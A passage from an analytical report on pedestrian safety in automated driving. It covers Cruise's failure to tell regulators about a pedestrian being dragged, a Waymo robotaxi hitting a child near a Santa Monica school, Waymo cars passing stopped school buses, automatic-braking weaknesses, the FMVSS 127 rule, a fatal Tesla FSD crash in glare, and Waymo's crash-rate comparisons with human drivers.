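| NHTSA | The video froze or cut out, and staff did not mention the dragging | That afternoon |
| California DMV | Staff did not mention the dragging; the two sides dispute which video Cruise played | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | A Cruise employee phoned but did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
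| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | They watched the full video and asked about the movement, which Cruise confirmed | Shown at the meeting |

Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her, hours after its leaders knew this was wrong. They were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan.

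Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It thought it implausible that Cruise had planned to hide the dragging, since the company had sent NHTSA the full video the same day. That argument is reasonable, but the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. The firm also heard accounts of Cruise staff being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. A forensic check of the presenter's computer did not establish which video the DMV had seen, and one Cruise employee at the meeting agreed with the DMV that the full video was not shown.

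Quinn Emanuel concluded that this dispute was irrelevant, because Cruise should have told regulators about the dragging in words. The omission also affected safety, because a regulator who believed the car had stopped and not moved again had little reason to suspect a fault in the rest of the fleet. Cruise's driverless cars kept operating in San Francisco for three weeks with the same post-collision software.

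The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the car's behaviour raised concerns about the safety of Cruise's other driverless cars and that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Vogt and many of the managers involved left the company, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce in December.

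Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first two written crash reports to NHTSA, despite a federal requirement to describe what happened after a crash. It first included the dragging in a report on 3 November. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations, software changes and traffic violations for at least two years. It had separately offered $75,000 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case.

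By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating. Koopman argues that poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, was the main reason the company had to stop running its robotaxis in 2023. The DMV's order only partly supports this, because the first reason listed in it was the way the car had behaved.

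## Robotaxis near schools: a child struck in Santa Monica and stopped buses passed

At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl as she ran across a street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. During the same school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, sometimes while children were getting on or off.

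A large SUV hid the girl from the robotaxi until just before the impact, so the dispute is over whether the car should have been driving more slowly. The buses were in plain view with their lights flashing, and the robotaxis passed them anyway.

### The collision in Santa Monica

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and a school security camera, the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was heading north on 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around its front and ran across the road, passing behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She had come from its left and was struck by its front right corner,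 so she had almost cleared its path.

The girl fell, then walked to the far kerb. The robotaxi stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. By contrast, Cruise's car in San Francisco had started to pull over on its own within a fraction of a second.

The Waymo car was not speeding when it hit her, because the limit there was 25 mph. But it had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, and the NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that zone. The car could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 with ordinary acceleration of about 1 m/s², or it could already have been over the limit. NHTSA is examining whether it kept to the posted limits. The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and did not give a probable cause.

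### Choosing a speed for a hidden child

The Suburban was tall enough to hide the girl even from a lidar on the robotaxi's roof, so a better sensor would not have helped. The robotaxi could only have protected her by leaving enough room to stop.

In Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It did not give the distance or the delay. Suppose that the brakes acted 0.3 seconds after she came into view and then slowed the car at a steady 7 m/s². The stopping-distance formula then puts the car about 5.9 metres from her when she appeared. Here is what would have happened at other speeds from the same distance:

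| Speed when she came into view | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.8 m | stops 3.1 m short |
| 15 mph | 5.2 m | stops 0.7 m short |
| 17 mph | 6.4 m | hits her at 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 8.4 m | hits her at 13 mph |
| 25 mph | 12.3 m | hits her at 21 mph |

A car at 15 mph would have stopped in time whatever delay and braking are assumed, though these affect the exact distances. Braking distance depends on the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more road (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). A slower car also covers less ground before the brakes act. If Waymo's figures are right, a car that had kept to the 15 mph limit of the zone it had just left would not have hit the child, while a car at the legal limit for that spot would have hit her hard.

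A driver or a computer can't know in advance where a child will appear, but it can measure the sideways gap between its own path and the vehicles it is passing. Call that gap g and the child's running speed u. After coming into view, the child needs g/u seconds to reach the car's path. In the worst case, the car is due to arrive at the same moment, so it has to stop within the distance it would otherwise have covered in that time:

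v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ v × g / u, or v ≤ 2a × (g/u − t).

A car that is any closer gets there before the child, although the child may still run into its side. For a child running at 3 metres per second, with the same delay and braking as before, the highest safe speed is about 6 mph with a gap of 1.5 metres, 11 mph with 2 metres and 22 mph with 3 metres. Each extra half metre raises that speed by about 5 mph, so moving over can help as much as slowing down. A driver who takes a full second to start braking needs more than 3 metres at any speed.

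With a gap of 1 metre, the safe speed falls to about 1 mph. Nobody drives that slowly past every parked car, and a robotaxi that did would block the street. Designers therefore have to estimate how likely it is that a child is hidden. A queue of cars by a school at 8:30 on a Friday morning is much more likely to hide a child than the same queue at midnight.

### Whether the car was cautious enough

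NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency said it would look at whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. It noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The NTSB's version is probably more reliable, because it came five weeks later and used the video. If it is right, the car had more warning, since parents often let children out of cars queuing outside a school.

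Waymo defends its car by saying that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model, but it is probably NIEON, which the company published in 2022. NIEON represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the developing conflict. It estimates when events stop matching what such a driver would expect, adds a response time based on real crashes and near misses, and simulates an attempt to avoid the collision.

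The estimate does not seem to underrate human reflexes. With the braking assumed above, a driver who braked only about 0.3 seconds later than the robotaxi did would have hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. A driver who took 0.8 seconds to brake would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

The comparison is weaker on speed. Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" suggests that the imaginary driver was also going at about 17 mph, but a careful person might have slowed down after seeing the queue. At 12 mph, even the slower-reacting driver in Waymo's comparison would have stopped before reaching her. A fairer test would use the actual speeds of careful drivers passing that school at drop-off time. Waymo's estimate is good evidence that its car reacted quickly, but little evidence that it was cautious enough beforehand.

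NHTSA is also evaluating a claim that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones. The claim comes from a petition backed by videos of several incidents, and the evaluation covers about 1,000 Cybercabs and Model Ys, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). As of mid-October 2026, NHTSA had not decided whether to open a full investigation. If the claim is true, the cars need more distance to stop in the places where they are most likely to have to stop suddenly.

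A car can also frighten people even when it stops for them. On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell in a San Francisco crosswalk just as a Waymo car was moving off from a stop sign. Her father rushed forward with her pushchair to block the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026). He believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo says that its sensors had detected them both and that the car had stopped before he stepped in.

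The two accounts differ mainly on the order of events, which the car's recordings should show. Waymo's account is physically plausible, since even at 10 mph the car would have needed only about 3 metres to stop. The father's reaction was also reasonable, because although he had seen the car signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, he could not check that it would stop, and waiting to find out would have put his daughter at risk.

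### Passing stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Drivers behind it must stop and stay stopped, as must oncoming drivers on an undivided road. The law makes them wait because the bus can hide children from view. A self-driving car that recognises the signals therefore does not have to estimate how likely it is that a child is hidden.

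On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away along the other side. The bus's lights were flashing, and it had extended its stop arm and its crossing arm, a bar on the front bumper that keeps children from walking where the driver can't see them. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency judged that similar earlier incidents were likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

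The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin school district to review footage from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymo, but by 20 November the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). None of the incidents led to a reported collision.

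In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD demanded that the company stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. It said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

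### What the recall fixed

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December. Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had existed for some time without causing this problem, but a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on.

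The robotaxi misread the context. The bus was stopped while children boarded, so the robotaxi did not need to get out of its way.

After the fix, the software no longer treated keeping out of the bus's way as more important than staying stopped while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The December recall formally reported this update and added no new software.

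Five of the violations in Austin's letter happened after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. The rollout took another 12 days, so some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, although some press coverage treated the violations as proof that the update had failed.

Later incidents are better evidence. By mid-January the district's count of violations had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December, the district had lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two robotaxis. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed the test.

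### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

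The assistant replied "No". The bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The Waymo car drove past.

Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant replied. The NTSB has not explained the assistant's mistake or described what the assistant could see. The cause could have been a poor image, a badly timed view of the lights, the sight of other cars passing, or haste, and each would need a different remedy.

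In the Cruise crash, a remote assistant could have helped by telling the car to stay still. Here the car was already waiting, as it should have been, and the request for help made it less safe. The software should have been able to detect whether the signals were on without a person's help. If it couldn't, waiting would have caused only a short delay, because most school buses leave within a minute or two. Waymo could have programmed the car to stay put until the bus moved, or required a second person to agree before it passed. It could also have had the software reject a "No" from the assistant when the car's cameras showed an extended stop arm.

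In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and to explain how the software or a remote assistant decided that a car could pass one.

### Why the fix did not hold

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. This recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem and can lead to a demand for another. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not determined why and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

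A rough guess at the minimum is 13 incidents after 17 November. Waymo had linked 12 citations to the fault, all from before that date. If NHTSA counted all 12, a majority afterwards means more than 12 later incidents.

The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then is much longer, so the rate of incidents may well have fallen. But a complete fix would have left almost no incidents.

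Waymo probably fixed only one of several causes. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven were not among the 12 citations that Waymo blamed on the fault. Some of these may not have led to a citation that Waymo knew about, but others may have had a different cause.

Koopman objected in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation covers only cars that were stopping or had stopped, while many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed. Hafezizadeh also said that some of the cars did not stop.

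Some cars may have failed to recognise the signals. Waymo told a local television station that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which it probably would not have needed if the only fault was in the rule about blocking buses. The question sent to the remote assistant in January also suggests that the software could not always tell whether the signals were on. The assistant's answer was a separate cause, which changing the rule would not have prevented.

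The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* suggested that Waymo's cars picked up bad human habits as the company tried to make them more assertive. Koopman wondered whether Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, which replaces many separate steps with one large trained model and makes a particular behaviour harder for engineers to correct. Either of these broader theories could be true, but there is little public evidence for them.

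Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools were closed for much of the summer and violations are much less likely to lead to citations where buses have no cameras.

### Whether robotaxis should drive near school buses

Koopman argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain as soon as it realised its cars were handling them badly. The cars would then have avoided these buses where possible and shut down safely if they met one. His suggestions include keeping away from scheduled stops at pick-up times and treating every stopped school bus as if children were boarding. Austin's school district has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016.

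Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of driving every school day if it had stopped service at the times the district wanted. Treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading would add only an occasional wait of a few minutes, mostly behind parked or broken-down buses. This would also work when the software could not read the bus's lights, but not when it failed to recognise the bus at all.

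Waymo pointed to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year. Koopman compared violations per car and put the rate at 12% for the robotaxis, based on 24 violations by a fleet of about 200, and roughly 1% for the city's other cars.

That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi spends much more time on the road each day. NHTSA's figures from October 2025 imply that each Waymo car drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as far as an ordinary American car. Adjusting for mileage would cut the gap from roughly twelvefold to threefold. The estimate is crude, partly because nobody has published how often either group meets a stopped bus, but it doesn't support the idea that Waymo's cars were better than people at this task.

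Human drivers also seem to learn from a fine. An assistant chief of the district's police said about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. Citing one robotaxi changes nothing until Waymo's engineers find the cause and update the fleet. Waymo said its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September and the first cars got the fix six weeks later. Until then, the fleet kept driving with the same fault, including during the school run.

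## Automatic braking and driver assistance: which pedestrians are missed

Robotaxis run in only some cities, but people across the United States and Europe regularly cross the road in front of cars with automatic emergency braking. These systems prevent many daylight collisions with pedestrians but have worked much less well at night, when most pedestrian deaths in the United States occur.

### When a car should brake for a pedestrian

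The software usually relies on a camera behind the windscreen, often with a radar at the front of the car. It tracks the people ahead, predicts their paths and calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to a person divided by the speed at which the car is approaching them. If a person's path crosses the car's and the time is short, the car sounds a warning. If the driver doesn't respond, it brakes hard.

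A car that brakes early will sometimes stop for people who were about to stop at the kerb anyway. A car that brakes late will hit some people it could have avoided. Dividing the stopping distance by the car's speed v gives the latest time before impact at which the software can decide to brake and still stop the car:

T = t + v / (2a)

Suppose the delay t is 0.3 seconds, the deceleration a is 7 m/s², and a pedestrian is walking at 1.4 m/s towards the middle of the path of a car 1.9 metres wide.

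| Car's speed | Latest decision | Pedestrian's distance from the car's path at that moment | Impact speed if the software waits until they enter the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 1.1 s before impact | 0.6 m | 18 mph |
| 37 mph | 1.5 s before impact | 1.1 m | 31 mph |
| 45 mph | 1.7 s before impact | 1.5 m | 39 mph |

At 45 mph, a car has to start braking while a pedestrian is still a metre and a half to the side of its path and may yet stop on the pavement. Most people in that position do stop and wait. Carmakers can avoid braking for them by programming the car to brake only once someone steps out, but by then braking can do little for those who keep walking.

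### Performance in the dark

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, found that pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crash rates by 27% overall but has little effect on dark roads (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). People who choose cars with this feature may also drive more carefully, which could account for some of the 27% but not for why the benefit fades in the dark, since the same people drive the same cars at night.

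A more likely explanation is that cameras need light, and dipped headlights reach only a short distance. Someone crossing from the far side of an unlit road may enter the beam too late for the car to stop.

In night-time track tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided an impact 60% of the time in 2025, up from none in 2019, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Track tests can't show whether the technology is already significantly reducing night-time crashes, as the journal claimed. The average car on US roads is more than 12 years old, so it will take many years for most cars to perform like the ones AAA tested in 2025.

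### Reflective clothing

Clothing that helps human drivers notice a pedestrian can make braking software miss them. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), conducted for IIHS, tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester under different levels of road lighting. The adult-sized dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with reflective strips, or a highly reflective jacket with black trousers, according to Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*.

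The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one. According to *Study* (Ionescu, 2025), the Honda and the Mazda failed to stop when the dummy wore reflective strips. The strips were in a pattern similar to the one road workers wear, so the failure affects people who work in traffic.

Reflective material sends a headlight's beam straight back towards the car. In the camera's image, the strips may be so bright that the body around them disappears, leaving a few shapes that look more like a road marker than a person. This explanation is plausible, but the test measured only how the cars responded, so it could not confirm the cause.

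Results also varied between cars in AAA's tests, where high-visibility clothing of the kind roadside assistance workers wear improved some cars' performance at night and stopped others from detecting pedestrians at all. Pedestrians can't tell which kind of car is approaching, but reflective clothing is still worth wearing because in most encounters the driver brakes without the software intervening. The Subaru's result suggests that carmakers can fix the problem, and IIHS has said that some need to.

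### Children, women and skin tone

*Bias Behind the Wheel*, a 2023 King's College London study, tested whether eight research detectors miss some groups of pedestrians more than others. The researchers used real street images from four widely used datasets and labelled the pedestrians by gender, age and skin tone. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. At night, they missed women more often than men.

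The later version of the study found balanced performance across skin tones overall. The study is best known for an early draft, which reported that the detectors missed people with dark skin about 7.5 percentage points more often than people with light skin, and that the gap grew in poor light. That figure is no longer good evidence of a general gap, though there could still be a gap in some conditions.

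The study tested research detectors on single images, not the software in production cars. Carmakers train their software on their own images and may add radar, and tracking a person across video frames gives the software several chances to detect them. The gaps in real cars could be smaller or larger than those the study found.

Children are harder to detect with any camera because they are smaller. A child who is 1.1 metres tall takes up only about 42% as much of the image as a 1.7-metre adult at the same distance. If a detector works reliably only once a figure is 50 pixels tall, and an adult appears that tall from 34 metres away, the child does so only from 22 metres. A car at 30 mph that takes half a second to start braking needs 19.5 metres to stop on a dry road, so it would stop 14.5 metres short of the adult but only 2.5 metres short of the child.

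Wheelchair users and people crouching or lying in the road are also low, and their outlines differ from those of the walking adults who appear most often in street images. Cruise's software began to lose track of the pedestrian in San Francisco when the Nissan knocked her down. Track tests mostly use dummies that stand, walk or run, so a good result is weak evidence that a car would stop for someone in a wheelchair or on the ground.

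### What the US standard requires

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

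In the track tests for pedestrians, the car must not touch the dummy. An adult dummy walks across the road in daylight and again in darkness, with the car travelling at up to 37 mph. A child dummy runs out from behind parked cars, in daylight only, with the car travelling at up to 31 mph. At higher speeds, up to 45 mph, the car must brake for a crossing pedestrian but does not have to avoid hitting them. None of the tests uses reflective clothing or a wheelchair.

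NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked the agency to reconsider. NHTSA left the rule largely unchanged in November 2024, and the group's president, John Bozzella, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" without really improving safety. The carmakers argue that to avoid all contact at these speeds, a car must brake much earlier than drivers expect, so the car behind may hit it.

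The objection has some merit. At 37 mph, by the estimate above, a car has to start braking while the pedestrian is still more than a metre outside its path. The standard's tests for false braking have the car drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars, but none includes a pedestrian who walks up to the kerb and stops. A carmaker could therefore pass every test with software that often brakes for people only waiting to cross. But this is a better argument for adding such a test than for dropping the requirement to avoid pedestrians.

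The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). Small manufacturers would have until September 2032, and the public will have 60 days to comment, according to *美擬延後自動緊急煞車強制令兩年 放寬車廠至2031年合規* (林, 2026). The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal, although the agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final.

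NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In 2024 the agency's deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, had called it mature enough to require in all new cars, according to Fleet Maintenance. AAA's results partly support both views, because the systems perform greatly better at night than in 2019 but are still far from avoiding every impact.

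Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it was confusing when the government is also speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. The comparison is imperfect because most driverless cars carry more expensive sensors than ordinary cars. NHTSA estimates that the standard would save 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay would mean about 720 more deaths. The actual number is probably lower, because some cars will meet the standard before they have to.

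### The death that led to the Tesla investigation

Some driver-assistance systems steer, accelerate and brake continuously, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla calls its version Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD.

Two vehicles crashed on Interstate 17 in Arizona just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, blocking one lane, according to a police account published by KQED. Two people in a Toyota 4Runner stopped and got out to direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y hit their car and one of them, 71-year-old Johna Story, who died at the scene.

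The Tesla was using FSD, and blinding sun glare had caused the earlier collisions, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Story was the first pedestrian whose death was publicly linked to Tesla's automated driving technology. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case has since settled on undisclosed terms.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in glare, fog or dust, including this one. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Story's death is the only fatality in the nine crashes, and NHTSA is reviewing six more incidents that may be related.

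The investigation centres on whether FSD can detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

An alert that late is almost useless. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop, so the alert has to come at least 3.6 seconds before impact. The driver may need longer if automation has made them complacent, as it seems to have done with Uber's operator in Tempe.

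Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, seven months after Story's death and one day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. There may have been more than nine, because limitations in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for similar crashes. Nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in glare, fog or dust, so its crash rate in those conditions can't be calculated or compared with that of human drivers.

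In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also asked how Tesla had reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether the software missed more real hazards as a result. Finally, NHTSA asked whether 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, overstate what the system can do. One was that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and a driver who believes that has less reason to take over in fog.

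Tesla had until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). No recall appears to have followed so far.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Musk argues that people drive using only their eyes, so cars should be able to drive using only cameras. He also argues that radar makes the system less safe. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote to Electrek's editor, according to the site's article *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Ordinary radar can indeed cause false alarms, because things like drain covers return strong echoes.

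The IIHS clothing test offers some support for this view. The Subaru, which did best, uses two forward cameras and no forward radar, while the Honda and the Mazda each combine a camera with radar. A second type of sensor therefore does not guarantee good pedestrian detection. But the test involved only three cars on a dark track, with no low sun, fog or dust.

Critics of Tesla's camera-only approach point out that nearly all other companies developing driverless cars also use radar and lidar. Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Musk told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek says such radar is now widely available.

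NHTSA has also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title because the contents are not public.

Musk's comparison with human eyesight is least convincing in glare. Glare had just caused human drivers to crash at the place where Story died, so matching human vision would not have been enough there. But people usually know when they are dazzled and can slow down, and a camera-only car could do the same if its software detected the glare in time. Tesla says it has changed the cameras on older cars and that a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon counting", deals with glare. Better processing cannot recover light that thick fog or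 dust has blocked.

It is unclear whether the radar Tesla removed would have saved Story. Software often discounts stationary objects on radar, and she was near a stopped car. But the Tesla would probably have protected her by braking for the 4Runner, even without detecting her separately. Lidar could have measured the 4Runner's position without depending on sunlight, although fog and dust also weaken lidar.

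A camera can keep a car from stopping for a false radar echo, but only if the camera has a clear view. Suppose the odds of a stopped vehicle in the lane ahead are 1 to 1,000, and the radar then returns an echo that is 50 times as likely if a vehicle is there. The odds rise to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. If the camera has a clear view and shows an empty road, an image 100 times as likely when no vehicle is there, the odds fall to 1 to 2,000 and the car should carry on. If glare has blinded the camera, its image provides no evidence and the probability stays at 5%. The car should then stop if hitting someone is 99 times as bad as stopping for nothing, because stopping is the better choice at any probability above 1%.

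A car with both radar and cameras still needs a reliable way to detect when its cameras are blinded, the same capability that NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's cars. Without it, the software will treat a washed-out image as an empty road and override the radar.

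## How often driverless cars injure people on foot, compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, or about one every 39 million miles. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had 93 such crashes, or about one every 3 million miles.

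| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts include every crash of each type, regardless of fault. The girl hit near the school in Santa Monica is presumably one of the seven pedestrians. The estimated intervals account for chance in Waymo's small counts but treat the human figures as exact. A fleet that averages from 2.8 to 14.4 pedestrian injuries over that distance could plausibly have had seven.

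Three months earlier, Waymo had reported six pedestrian and nine cyclist injury crashes over 220.6 million miles. The totals therefore rose by one pedestrian crash and no cyclist crashes over the next 50.7 million miles.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The figures for human drivers are based on police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars mostly use, which excludes freeways.

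It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the cars look almost twice as bad as they are. The choice of measure matters less for pedestrian crashes, which usually involve only one vehicle.

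Next, Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix would average 3.1, which is the fair comparison.

Waymo also corrects for crashes that were not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The 32% is a national average, so the correction could be wrong for pedestrians in these cities. Without the correction, the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and the reduction falls from 93% to 89%. For cyclists, the reduction falls from 86% to 80%. Waymo does not apply this correction to serious injuries.

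The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Waymo says the share of its fleet's miles driven overnight is about four times the average driver's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so this omission probably makes Waymo look slightly worse overall. The effect on pedestrian injuries is less clear, because fewer people are walking then.

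Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The first comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians and with cyclists. None of the 11 crash types it examined was significantly more common than among human drivers. The newest figures use the same method but come from an update on Waymo's website.

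### What outside researchers found

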